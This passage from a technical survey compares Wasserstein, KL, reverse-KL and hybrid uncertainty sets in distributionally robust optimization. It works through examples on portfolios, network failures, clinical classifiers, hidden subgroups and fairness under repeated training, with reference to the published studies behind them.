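The radius matters in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's portfolio experiment. A simulated investor divided money among ten assets with mean yearly returns from 3 to 30 per cent, where assets with higher returns were also riskier. The investor minimised the mean loss plus ten times the CVaR at level 0.2 (the average loss over the worst fifth of outcomes). Training sets had 30, 300 or 3,000 observations, with 200 simulation runs for each size. Because returns were normally distributed, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could calculate each portfolio's true performance exactly.

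The portfolio experiment used a 1-Wasserstein ball whose ground cost is the sum of the absolute changes in the ten asset returns. Under this cost, the adversary gains most by lowering the return of the asset with the largest portfolio weight. The steepest slope of the loss is 1 + 10/0.2 = 51 times that weight, and the penalty is this slope times the radius ε. A portfolio with everything in one asset therefore has a penalty of 51ε, while one with a tenth in each asset has a penalty of 5.1ε, so the robust portfolios approached equal weights as the radius grew.

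True performance improved as the radius ε rose from zero to a critical value, then got worse. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also recorded how often the true cost was no higher than the certificate Ĵ. This share rose with ε, and in all their simulations it climbed steeply towards 100 per cent near the critical value, though they could not prove that it must.

An investor can't observe true performance, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also chose the radius from the training data. In one version they trained on 80 per cent of the observations and picked the radius that performed best on the other 20 per cent. In another they used five-fold cross-validation, which repeats this check on five different parts of the data. The Wasserstein portfolios tended to perform better than those from ERM and from a rival robust method based on a goodness-of-fit test. ERM's estimate of its performance was too optimistic,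 especially with few observations.

The results were less favourable when Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn chose radii to make the certificate hold in 90 or 75 per cent of cases. The Wasserstein certificates held noticeably more often than intended. When they instead added a similarly calibrated constant to ERM's training loss, the resulting certificate held at close to the intended rate. An investor who only wants a reliable cost estimate may therefore not need a ball, although the Wasserstein ball can still lead to a better portfolio.

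The experiment did not include a KL ball, and the training data came from the same distribution as the returns used to evaluate the portfolios. The results therefore support using Wasserstein balls over ERM to address sampling error, but they don't show how Wasserstein balls compare with KL balls or perform under distribution shift.

### Rare failures

Unseen outcomes can also matter when the data are discrete. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2021) studies networks whose parts seldom fail. A planner chooses capacities, learns which parts have failed, and then reroutes what remains.

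The smallest example in Subramanyam and colleagues' paper has two customers who need 100 units each. Each customer can receive supplies through their own outer node or through a middle node that both share. The middle node fails with probability 1 per cent and each outer node with probability 0.25 per cent. Every missing unit costs 1,000. If the data contain no failures, ERM sends everything through the middle node, which is slightly cheaper. The next table gives the design from a 1-Wasserstein ball and the best design under the true probabilities, with approximate costs calculated from the paper's cost formula.

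| Design | Capacity per customer, outer and middle node | Building cost | Expected cost of shortages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 and 100 | 400 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| 1-Wasserstein ball | 67 and 33 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Best under the true probabilities | 100 and 100 | 800 | 5 | 805 |

The Wasserstein ball removes much of the excess cost even though the planner has never seen a failure. Its ground cost is one unit for each failed node, and the resulting design loses about 67 units of supply per failed node, whichever nodes fail. Subramanyam and colleagues show that any radius ε between 0 and 3 gives the same design.

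The ground cost matters a great deal. If every change costs one unit, however many nodes fail, the ball becomes a total variation ball. The adversary then always prefers to fail all three nodes, which loses all 200 units under any design. Extra capacity can't reduce this loss, so the planner returns to the ERM design. Subramanyam and colleagues did not test a KL ball, but it follows from the definition that when the data contain no failures, every KL ball contains only the empirical distribution, and the robust design is again the ERM design.

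Larger experiments used standard test models of power grids with 14, 30 and 118 connection points. About 10 per cent of the simulated observations included a failed line. Training sets had up to 1,000 observations, and each result is an average over 100 training sets. As in the portfolio experiment, the baseline was ERM. At the best of the radii tried, the Wasserstein method lowered costs by roughly 15, 10 and 5 per cent on the three grids. The advantage shrank as the data grew, and it nearly disappeared when failures were rare and cheap. In a network design problem with 20 nodes, the gain over ERM was at most 7 per cent. These results show that planning for unseen failures can lower costs, and a KL ball around the observed data can't account for such failures.

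### Does a guarantee need coverage?

Defenders of divergence balls reply that a learner needs a limit on the expected loss, and that a ball can provide one without containing the true distribution. For a fixed model, the small-radius formula for KL gives a penalty of √(2ρ Var(ℓ)). With ρ = 1.35/n, this penalty is 1.64 standard errors of the average loss, which gives the usual one-sided 95 per cent confidence limit. The limit is valid in large samples even if the data are continuous and the ball never contains their distribution. A model chosen from the same data needs a further argument, because the learner may have picked it for a sample loss that was low by chance.

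Work by advocates of Wasserstein balls strengthens this reply. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) cites a result by Blanchet and colleagues that the best radii for large samples shrink like 1/√n, although balls of this size are too small to contain the true distribution with any fixed confidence. The best radii in the portfolio experiment also shrank at about this rate, much faster than the coverage proof allows, so those portfolios did not perform well because the ball was guaranteed to contain the true distribution. Coverage is therefore a weaker objection to KL balls in ordinary training than its advocates claim.

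This argument is stronger under distribution shift. The formula above bounds the expected loss under the distribution that generated the sample. If the new state in Kido's example has earnings that never occurred in the trial, more data from the trial state won't show how the model performs on them.

The support objection also no longer applies when outcomes come from a short list and the data contain every item many times. For a survey with five possible answers and 10,000 responses, a KL ball of modest radius will usually contain the true distribution. But a discrete outcome space is not enough on its own. A network of 20 nodes has more than a million possible combinations of failures, and no operator will have seen most of them. The geometry objection still applies even with full data if some answers are closer to each other than others. On a five-point satisfaction scale, a respondent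 might easily tick 4 instead of 5, but a KL ball does not account for 4 being closer to 5 than 1 is.

### Choosing the ground cost

A Wasserstein ball accounts for outcomes close to those in the data, but someone must first decide which outcomes count as close. Subramanyam and colleagues propose that events a short distance apart should have similar probabilities, and that rarer events should lie farther from the normal state. A planner who follows the second suggestion needs some idea of which failures are rare before the data contain any.

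Modelers have a great deal of freedom in choosing the transport cost. The duality result in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) covers general cost functions, and Gao and Kleywegt credit Blanchet and Murthy with observing that the cost need not be symmetric. For example, a clinic whose sensor errs only by reading too low could assign a low cost to raising a reading and a high cost to lowering it.

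In classification, the designer must also choose how much changing a label adds to the transport cost. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues define the cost of moving an example as the distance between the old and new inputs, plus a constant c if the label flips. They show that, for a linear classifier, the adversary divides the radius between moving inputs and flipping labels, depending on which raises the loss more.

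Suppose four patients each have one test reading x and a label y, which is +1 for complications and −1 for none. A model gives each patient a score s, and its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), is zero if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Model A uses the reading itself as the score, which gives ys values of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 for the four patients. Model B halves every score. Model C gives everyone a score of zero, so it predicts nothing. With p = 1 and ε = 0.2, the worst-case losses are as follows.

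| Charge for flipping a label | Model A | Model B | Model C | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1 | B |
| 0 | 2.83 | 1.91 | 1 | C |

With an infinite charge, the adversary can only change the readings. This adds ε times the slope of the score to the average loss, or 0.2 for Model A and 0.1 for Model B. Model A keeps its lead, and the ball protects the clinic against errors in the test.

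When flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, the adversary gains most by flipping the label of the patient about whom the model is most confident. The flip raises that patient's loss from 0 to 4 under Model A, but only to 2.5 under Model B. The radius allows 20 per cent of the total mass to be flipped, so the average loss rises by 0.8 under Model A and 0.5 under Model B. The ball now protects against a few wrong records and favours less confident scores.

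If flipping a label adds nothing to the Wasserstein distance, the adversary can give every patient whichever label produces the higher loss. The labels then carry no information, and the model's best response is to make an uninformative prediction for every patient.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that an infinite ground cost for changing a label reproduces the familiar method of ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the model's coefficients. They object that this choice assumes perfectly accurate labels, which they consider untenable in most applications. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) still uses a ground cost that prevents mass from moving between labels.

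Setting an infinite distance between different outcomes also undermines the coverage argument. If 12 of 100 patients in the data had complications, every distribution in the ball has a complication rate of exactly 12 per cent, so the ball excludes a true rate of 12.5 per cent at any radius. In regression, the infinite distance restricts the ball to outcomes already in the data, as Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note. If the outcome is continuous, the ball therefore excludes the true distribution, as a KL ball does. A Wasserstein ball can cover the truth in these problems only if its designer sets a finite distance between different outcomes, and in the example above that distance determined which model won.

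## The case for KL balls

Every distribution in a KL ball around the empirical distribution reweights the collected records. Advocates of Wasserstein balls object to this restriction, but advocates of KL balls defend it because it prevents the adversary from inventing a patient or a photograph that could never occur. KL balls also don't require a ground cost. And reweighting can represent a problem many practitioners worry about, where a model does well on average but badly for a group hidden in the data.

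### Worst cases made of real records

A KL divergence stays the same if the clinic changes its units of blood pressure, takes logarithms or replaces each record with a code number, as long as different records stay different. Any of these changes can alter a Wasserstein distance. With a KL ball, the clinic also doesn't have to make choices like how far apart two labels are. In the previous section, that distance determined which of the three classifiers was chosen.

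Hu and Hong show that KL balls require little computation for limits on probabilities as well as for average losses. Suppose a hospital wants the probability of running out of beds to stay below 5 per cent under every distribution within a KL divergence of 0.1 from its forecast. This is equivalent to keeping the probability below about 0.27 per cent under the forecast itself, so the hospital can use its existing planning software with a stricter limit.

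KL balls are also useful for simulation models. Lam's *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (2013) measures how much a performance measure, such as the average wait in a queue, could change if the assumed input distributions were wrong by a given KL divergence. The analyst doesn't have to guess which alternative distributions to try.

Duchi and Namkoong (2018) argue in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that divergence balls remain practical for large learning problems, whereas Wasserstein balls have exact, tractable formulas only in restrictive cases. They grant that Wasserstein balls are attractive because their worst cases can include unseen data.

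### Groups hidden in the data

Suppose a group makes up a share α of the nominal distribution P. Restricting the data to this group multiplies the probability of each member by 1/α and sets all other probabilities to zero. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then log(1/α) for every member, so its average is the same:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right]=\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

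The KL divergence of a group's distribution from the full data distribution is at most about 2.3 if the group makes up 10 per cent of the data, and about 4.6 if it makes up 1 per cent. A KL ball of radius about 2.3 therefore contains the distribution of every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of the data. In a clinic's data, these groups might include patients over 65, patients admitted at night, and groups that no column in the records identifies. The worst-case loss over the ball is an upper limit on the average loss of each of these groups, even if nobody has specified them.

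In the clinic's choice between Models A and B, a radius of 2.3 lets the adversary put all the weight on the 10 older patients. The worst-case losses are 0.60 for Model A and 0.20 for Model B, so the clinic chooses Model B without using the patients' ages. It should allow some margin in the radius, however, because a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population might supply only 7 of the 100 records, and putting all the weight on those 7 requires a radius of 2.66.

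The formula guarantees that the ball contains every such group, but it also contains many other distributions. Duchi and Namkoong describe the exact connection between group size and the radius of a divergence ball as challenging. CVaR fits the purpose more closely because, at level α, it equals the average loss of the worst group of share α. The next table compares three sets that each contain every 10 per cent group in a data set of 100 records.

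| Set | Size needed for a 10 per cent group | Largest weight it allows on one record |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | Each weight at most 10 times its original value | 10% |
| Chi-square ball | Radius 9 | 31% |
| KL ball | Radius 2.3 | 64% |

A learner who cares only about groups of a known minimum size would therefore do better with CVaR than with KL. KL may still be preferable because its exponential weights use every record, while CVaR at this level trains on only the 10 with the highest losses.

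Duchi and Namkoong work out what happens when the best prediction differs between groups. In one example, a learner must predict a single value for everyone under squared-error loss, and each group's outcomes scatter in the same way around the group's own mean. As α falls towards zero, the CVaR solution moves from the overall mean to the point that minimizes the greatest distance to any group mean. If the group means are 0, 1 and 10, this point is 5, whatever the groups' shares. Without seeing the group labels, the learner reaches the solution that someone with the labels would choose to protect the worst-off group, although 5 isn't close to any group's mean.

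Duchi and Namkoong trained linear models on 2,000 simulated examples in which one input had a stronger effect in the 5 per cent of cases where it was unusually high. They defined the uncertainty sets with divergences from a family that includes chi-square and approaches KL at one end. Larger radii reduced tail losses and slightly raised the average loss.

Protection against large shifts also requires more data, because the worst-case loss depends on rare, high losses that are hard to estimate. Duchi and Namkoong index their family of divergences by a power k. For chi-square (k = 2), the error in the worst-case loss falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so reducing it by a factor of 10 takes about 100 times as much data. For k = 1.5, the error falls roughly as 1/∛n, and the same reduction takes about 1,000 times as much. In the least favourable cases, no method can improve on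 these rates by more than logarithmic factors. The rate keeps getting worse as k approaches 1, the limit that gives KL, and the finite-sample guarantee does not cover KL itself.

### Repeated training and user retention

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known study of hidden groups. It concerns services such as speech recognition, where developers retrain a model on data from the people who still use it. If the model works poorly for people in a minority group, some of them leave, the next training set contains fewer of them, and the next model may work even worse for that group.

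Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even to groups of equal size. Suppose one group's outcomes are all −1, the other's are all +1, and the model predicts a single number. The fair prediction is 0, which gives each user a squared error of 1. If users stay with probability exp(−loss), about 37 per cent of each group remain, and equal numbers of new users join each group. If chance then makes one group slightly larger, the average outcome moves towards that group and the prediction moves with it, so the group's loss falls and more of its members stay. Each round of training widens a small gap between the groups by about 10 per cent, and ordinary training eventually settles on a prediction that favours one group.

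Hashimoto and colleagues replaced ERM with training against a chi-square ball rather than a KL ball. They report that chi-square did better in their experiments than other divergences. To protect every group with a share of at least α, they set the radius to (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for a 10 per cent group. This is larger than necessary, because the direct calculation used for KL above gives 1/α − 1, or 9, for chi-square. With 100 records, a radius of 81 would let the adversary put 91 per cent of the weight on a single record. The oversized radius matters less in practice, because a learner can tune a loss threshold instead. Training then ignores every example whose loss is below the threshold and penalises the others by the square of the amount by which their loss exceeds it.

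In a simulated classification task, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under empirical risk minimization, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, but with the chi-square ball it stayed at about 80 per cent.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocomplete systems with 1,000 paid participants. The systems were simple language models trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with varying shares of each dialect. Each participant retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one system, then rated it from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to simulate changes in the number of users over time. For the minority dialect, robust training raised retention from 70 to 85 per cent of users and the median rating from 3.7 to 4.0. Both measures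 fell slightly for the other dialect.

The study supports training by reweighting, but its participants typed other people's tweets, and nobody observed real users leaving over several rounds. Participants' comments suggest that part of the gain came from how much they valued slang completion, which the training loss did not measure. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the group with the highest losses may not have suffered discrimination. They add that outliers can resemble a minority.

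### Groups that nobody had in mind

A ball that contains every group of a given size also contains groups that no one would choose to protect. Suppose all the clinic's patients have identical records, and 10 per cent of them develop complications by chance. A model predicts a probability q for everyone, and its loss is the squared error. ERM sets q to 0.1, the true rate. The patients with complications are a 10 per cent group, so a KL ball of radius 2.3 contains the distribution in which every patient has complications. It also contains the one in which nobody does. The worst-case loss is the larger of (1 − q)² and q², so the robust model sets q to 0.5. This is five times the true rate, and it protects a group defined only by chance complications.

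One remedy is to consider only groups defined by the inputs. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) does this, protecting against changes in the distribution of X while keeping the distribution of Y given X fixed. In the example, all patients have the same inputs, so the inputs can't divide them into groups, and the model keeps q at 0.1. However, this remedy loses protection against Y|X shifts and still covers many groups of no particular interest.

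Chance variation in the outcome doesn't always distort the model. Duchi and Namkoong consider linear regression in which the model has the right form and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The true coefficients are then the least likely to produce an error above any given size, so they minimise both the average loss and the worst-case loss over every divergence ball. The clinic's noise is not symmetric, because only 10 per cent of patients have a complication.

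The choice of loss can also remove the protection. Suppose the clinic counts errors, so each patient's loss is either 0 or 1. Model C makes no errors on 90 per cent of patients but is wrong for 60 per cent of the minority who make up the rest, so its overall error rate is 6 per cent. Model D is wrong for 8 per cent of patients in both groups. The worst-case distribution puts more weight on the patients a model gets wrong, whichever group they belong to. With a KL ball of radius 2.3, the worst-case error rates are about 92 per cent for Model C and 97 per cent for Model D, so the robust learner picks Model C, as ERM would.

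Hu and Hong prove that, in general, the KL ball leaves the best decision unchanged when the loss is the probability of an event. Both worst-case error rates are valid upper limits on the minority's error rate, but they are too loose to help the minority. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the same looseness and find that the limit is tightest when losses vary much more between groups than within them. The problem is less severe for the losses used in training, which usually take many values, but a low worst-case loss over a KL ball still doesn't show which model treats a particular group best.

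### Shifts within reach of reweighting

A KL ball can contain Y|X shifts as well as changes in the mix of inputs. Duchi and Namkoong simulated a classification problem with five inputs, in which a linear rule determined the labels and 10 per cent of them were flipped at random. They trained models on 100 examples and tested them on data from rules that pointed in a different direction. ERM had the lowest average loss when the rule stayed the same, but the most cautious of the divergence methods had the lowest loss under large changes.

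The randomly flipped labels in the training data make this protection possible. If the rule reverses completely, the label that appeared 90 per cent of the time at each input now appears 10 per cent of the time, and vice versa. The KL divergence of the new population from the old one is 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or about 1.76. Without flipped labels, the divergence would be infinite, and no reweighting of the training data could produce a reversed label. The learner doesn't set a penalty for changing a label, but how far the labels can change depends on the disagreements already in the data.

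No KL ball around the empirical distribution includes new kinds of input. If the clinic has treated only adults, no radius protects a model against poor results for children. The subgroup formula implies the same, since the required radius, log(1/α), grows without limit as α approaches zero. This is a serious weakness for a learner who expects a new sensor or a new type of customer, but it matters less to one who serves a known population and worries about neglecting part of it.

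### An optimality theorem for reverse KL

Another argument for KL, specifically reverse KL, concerns sampling error. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) look for the best way to turn data into a cautious estimate of a decision's cost. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn had earlier developed the Wasserstein method in the previous section.

In their setting, a predictor is any rule that takes a decision and the empirical distribution P̂ of n observations and returns an estimated cost. The predictor disappoints when the true expected cost exceeds this estimate. A plain average of the observed costs typically disappoints about half the time, however large the sample. Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment to shrink at least as fast as exp(−rn), to leading order, for every decision and every possible true distribution. Among all the predictors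 that meet this requirement, one gives the lowest estimate for every decision and every data set:

$$\hat c_r=\max_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;:\;\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)\le r\right\}$$

The empirical distribution comes first in the divergence, so this is the worst-case loss over a reverse-KL ball whose radius is the required rate r. The theorem does not assume that the predictor comes from a robust problem. It also holds when the learner uses the predictor to choose the decision.

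The proof relies on Sanov's theorem, by which n observations from a true distribution Q look like P̂ with probability roughly exp(−n KL(P̂‖Q)). If Q lies strictly inside the reverse-KL ball of radius r around P̂, this probability shrinks more slowly than exp(−rn). A predictor whose estimate for P̂ is below the expected cost under Q would disappoint on all these samples, and so too often. Every acceptable estimate must therefore be at least as high as the largest expected cost in the ball. That worst-case cost is also an acceptable estimate, because it can disappoint only when the true distribution lies outside the ball, and the probability of this shrinks at the required rate.

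A Wasserstein ball that gives the same guarantee must therefore produce an estimate at least as high for every decision and every data set. The result depends on several conditions:

- There are finitely many possible outcomes.
- The observations are independent draws from the distribution that the decision will face, so there is no distribution shift.
- The cost varies continuously with the decision, and the set of decisions is closed and bounded.
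- The estimate varies continuously with the empirical distribution.

Van Parys and colleagues prove that, with n observations, the probability of disappointment is at most (n + 1)^d exp(−rn), where d is the number of possible outcomes. With r = 0.1 and five outcomes, this bound falls below 5 per cent at about 320 observations. With 100 outcomes, getting below 5 per cent takes more than 9,000.

Exponential decay is a demanding requirement because it keeps the radius fixed as the data grow, so the estimate never converges to the true cost. At r = 0.1, the small-radius formula gives a permanent excess of about 0.45 standard deviations of the cost. The theorem also ranks predictors by their estimates, and a lower estimate does not necessarily lead to a decision with a lower true cost.

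Many learners would accept a fixed 5 per cent chance of disappointment. A radius that shrinks like 1/n, with a constant taken from chi-square quantiles, is then enough. Kuhn and colleagues credit Lam with proving that reverse KL also gives the least conservative limit in this setting for large samples, and they report similar guarantees for a broader class of divergences. At such small radii, reverse KL, ordinary KL and a suitably scaled chi-square ball all add nearly the same multiple of the standard deviation, provided the data include every possible outcome. Lam's theorem therefore gives little reason to prefer one divergence over another at these radii, and it does not apply to the fixed-radius KL balls that protect hidden groups from a shift.

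The best shape for the ball also depends on how the data are generated. *A General Framework for Optimal Data-Driven Optimization* (Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn, 2020) extends the theorem to parametric families and to data with dependence over time, such as Markov chains and autoregressive processes. A robust problem is still optimal, but the distance that defines its ball comes from the rate at which unusual samples become improbable under the process. For independent draws from a finite set of values, that distance is reverse KL.

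A related method handles shifts that the learner partly understands. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, give the example of heart-disease data that over-represents older men. The learner knows only that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45. The method finds the distribution that fits this knowledge and has the smallest KL divergence from the data, then puts a reverse-KL ball around that distribution to deal with sampling error.

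If the clinic knew that 30 per cent of patients at its new branch would be over 65, this first step would raise the weight of each older patient from 1 to 3 per cent and lower each younger patient's to about 0.78 per cent. The ball would no longer need to be large enough to contain the move to the retirement town. But the guarantee assumes that the new population differs from the old one only by this smallest adjustment. If older patients in the town are also sicker than those in the records, the guarantee doesn't hold.

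### Outcomes missing from the data

Reverse KL partly answers the objection that KL balls ignore unseen outcomes. Suppose Q moves a share m of the mass to outcomes that are not in the data and scales down all the observed probabilities by the factor 1 − m. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i \hat p_i\,\log\frac{\hat p_i}{(1-m)\,\hat p_i}=-\log(1-m)$$

A distribution in a reverse-KL ball of radius r can place at most 1 − exp(−r) of its probability on unseen outcomes, because scaling all the observed probabilities down equally frees a given amount of probability with the smallest divergence. At r = 0.1, this limit is 9.5 per cent. Van Parys and colleagues consider the extreme case where every observation is the same. An ordinary KL ball then contains only the empirical distribution, while a reverse-KL ball allows the observed outcome's probability to fall as low as exp(−r).

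For discrete data, the reverse-KL ball of radius r is also the set of distributions under which the observed sample of size n is at least exp(−rn) times as likely as under the empirical distribution. With 30 observations and r = 0.1, that threshold is about 5 per cent. A distribution that gives a small probability to an unseen outcome can meet this threshold, so the ball can include it.

However, the adversary can place the unseen mass anywhere, because reverse KL does not account for the distance between outcomes. In the five-number example, the mean loss is 4 and the ordinary KL ball with ρ = 0.1 gives a worst case of 5.51. If outcomes can be as high as 100, the reverse-KL worst case with r = 0.1 is about 13.2. If they can be as high as 1,000, it is about 98.8. The adversary's freedom to place mass anywhere also explains the spikes at the highest possible demand in Gao and Kleywegt's newsvendor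 experiment. If the loss is unbounded over the possible outcomes, the worst-case loss is infinite for every positive radius, even if the loss grows very slowly. A learner using a Wasserstein ball can often avoid this by choosing a higher order p, but reverse KL has no such adjustment.

Like the ordinary KL ball, a reverse-KL ball around a finite sample cannot cover a continuous true distribution. Every distribution in the reverse-KL ball must give positive probability to each observed data point, because the divergence is infinite otherwise, and a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single point.

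A learner can restrict a reverse-KL ball to distributions on the observed outcomes, as most authors do with total variation. The worst-case loss is then finite for any sample, but the ball no longer includes distributions that give unseen outcomes positive probability.

These difficulties disappear when outcomes come from a finite list and have bounded costs. Planning problems with a fixed set of states often meet these conditions. The planner knows the possible next states but must estimate the probability of reaching each one, and an action may lead to a state it hasn't led to before. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) includes reverse KL, which it calls Burg entropy, among the divergences for such problems, and reduces a central step of the calculation to a convex problem in one variable.

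## The case for combining the two distances

A shift can change both the mix of cases and the recorded values. Suppose the clinic's new branch in the retirement town also uses a different laboratory, whose blood tests all read two units high. The share of older patients rises from 10 to 30 per cent, and many readings no longer match any old record, so no KL ball around the old records contains this population. A 1-Wasserstein ball can contain it, but only by treating the change in mix as movement between the age groups. If the two groups lie 40 units apart in the ground cost and have similar test results, moving 20 per cent of the mass between them uses 8 units of the radius, and the test error uses 2 more. A ball of radius 10 also contains a population in which every reading is wrong by 10 units.

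Researchers have built several uncertainty sets from both distances, but only some of them address the problem of implausible distributions in a Wasserstein ball. Transport-regularised divergences and smoothed KL balls let the adversary reweight and move data, so they are larger than the balls they combine. Sinkhorn balls and KL-regularised Wasserstein sets instead start from a Wasserstein ball and remove distributions that their designers consider implausible.

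### Reweighting first, then moving

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study sets in which the adversary turns P into a reweighted distribution R, then moves the mass of R to form Q. In the KL case, the divergence is the cheapest total cost of the two steps:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\inf_{R}\ \left\{\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)+\kappa\,W_p(Q,R)^p\right\}$$

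The number κ sets how much KL divergence is treated as equal to one unit of transport cost. The ambiguity set contains every Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r.

The dual combines the two earlier calculations. Put a price λ on the total cost. Once R is fixed, each point moves to its own best destination, as in a Wasserstein ball, which raises its loss to

$$\ell_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\left\{\ell(z')-\lambda\kappa\,d(z,z')^p\right\}$$

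Choosing R is then an ordinary KL problem with these raised losses, so exponential tilting solves it:

$$\sup_{D(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\inf_{\lambda>0}\ \left\{\lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\ell_\lambda/\lambda}\right]\right\}$$

In training, the learner alters each example to raise its loss, then gives the most weight to the examples whose altered versions have the highest losses. The following limits hold for continuous losses that satisfy the growth condition.

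| Change in the parameters | Limit of the worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| κ → ∞, r fixed | KL ball of radius r, because moving costs too much |
| κ → 0, with r = κεᵖ | p-Wasserstein ball of radius ε, because the reweighting budget vanishes |
| κ → 0, r fixed | Highest loss anywhere, because moving is free |
| r → 0, κ fixed | Average loss, as in ERM |
| r → ∞, κ fixed | Highest loss anywhere, including outside the data |

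In the five-number example, a KL ball with ρ = 0.1 and a 2-Wasserstein ball with ε = 1.51 both have a worst-case mean of 5.51. Setting r = 0.1 and κ = 0.044 gives a combined set that contains both balls, since the adversary can use the whole budget on either step. The adversary's best plan uses about half on each step. It raises the weight of the outcome 10 from 20 to 33 per cent, then moves every point up by 1.05, which gives a mean of 6.12.

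A combined set can still be tighter if the learner sizes it for a particular joint shift. For the clinic, with p = 1 and κ = 0.1, the change in mix contributes 0.15 and the test error contributes 0.2, so r = 0.35 is enough. The next table shows what else the clinic must prepare for with each set.

| Set just large enough for the joint shift | Test error it allows on every reading | Share of older patients it allows |
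|---|---|---|
| 1-Wasserstein ball, ε = 10 | 10 units | 35% |
| Combined set, κ = 0.1, r = 0.35 | 3.5 units | 42% |
| Combined set, κ = 1, r = 2.15 | 2.2 units | 98% |

With κ = 0.1, the clinic avoids most of the Wasserstein ball's excess test error and accepts a slightly larger change in mix. With κ = 1, it must prepare for a branch with almost no younger patients. The clinic therefore needs a rough idea of both shifts to choose κ well.

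Birrell and Shen prove that the lowest worst-case loss computed from n records is close to the one computed from the true distribution, and that the probability of a larger gap falls exponentially with n. They also prove that the model trained on the sample is nearly optimal for the true robust problem. These results hold at a fixed radius, which a learner needs to guard against distribution shift. For the combined sets, the results cover classification when the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate with the inputs, and when the adversary cannot change labels.

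The bound also requires enough examples of every class. If a class makes up 10 per cent of cases, the chance that it supplies less than 5 per cent of the sample is at most 0.61 with 100 records and at most 0.007 with 1,000. Birrell and Shen prove a similar guarantee for transport without reweighting, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the combined set. To support combining the two, they cite earlier experiments in which reweighting improved the robustness of adversarially trained classifiers.

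### Smoothed KL balls

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, combine the distances to deal with sampling error. They start from the optimality theorem for reverse KL, which assumes finitely many possible outcomes, and first strengthen its requirement. The estimated cost must now be high enough for all decisions at once, with a failure probability that shrinks like exp(−rn). The reverse-KL ball still gives the lowest estimates that meet this requirement.

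With infinitely many outcomes, the reverse-KL estimate can fail. Liu and colleagues construct a counterexample in which even a continuous loss doesn't prevent this. Their remedy is to move the empirical distribution P̂ slightly before measuring the divergence. A distribution Q belongs to the smoothed ball if some Q′ satisfies

$$W_1(Q',\hat P)\le\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,Q)\le r$$

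Because Q′ can spread each data point over a small region, a continuous Q can have a finite divergence from it. Liu and colleagues prove that the smoothed ball meets the stronger requirement for any positive δ, under minimal conditions on the loss, and that its estimates are nearly the lowest possible. They assume a closed and bounded set of outcomes.

Smoothing extends the guarantee but does not make the estimate less cautious. The smoothed ball contains the reverse-KL ball, so its worst case is at least as high, and the adversary can still place mass on the most extreme possible outcome.

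### Sinkhorn balls

The Sinkhorn distance adds a KL penalty to the transport plan. For a plan π that carries P to Q, a weight η and a reference distribution ν, it is

$$S_\eta(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \left\{\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[d(z,z')^p\right]+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes\nu)\right\}$$

Here P⊗ν is the plan that sends every point's mass to destinations drawn from ν, wherever the point started. If ν is continuous, a plan that sends each data point to a single destination has an infinite penalty. The adversary must therefore spread each point into a cloud, with more density where the loss is high and the distance short. Each cloud keeps its point's original weight of 1/n, so the KL term does not reweight the data points. In the five-number example, with half the squared distance as the transport cost and a uniform reference measure over the whole line, the worst case is five bell curves of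 variance η. When the radius gives a mean of 5.51, their centres lie 1.51 above the original points.

Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, introduced these balls and showed that the dual problem converges to the Wasserstein dual as η falls to zero. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, show that, at a fixed radius, the ball lies inside the corresponding transport ball and shrinks as η grows. As η goes to infinity, the ball shrinks to ν alone, or becomes empty if ν is too far from the data. If ν is continuous, the ball never contains the empirical distribution. At the smallest radius that keeps the ball nonempty, it contains only a blurred copy of the data.

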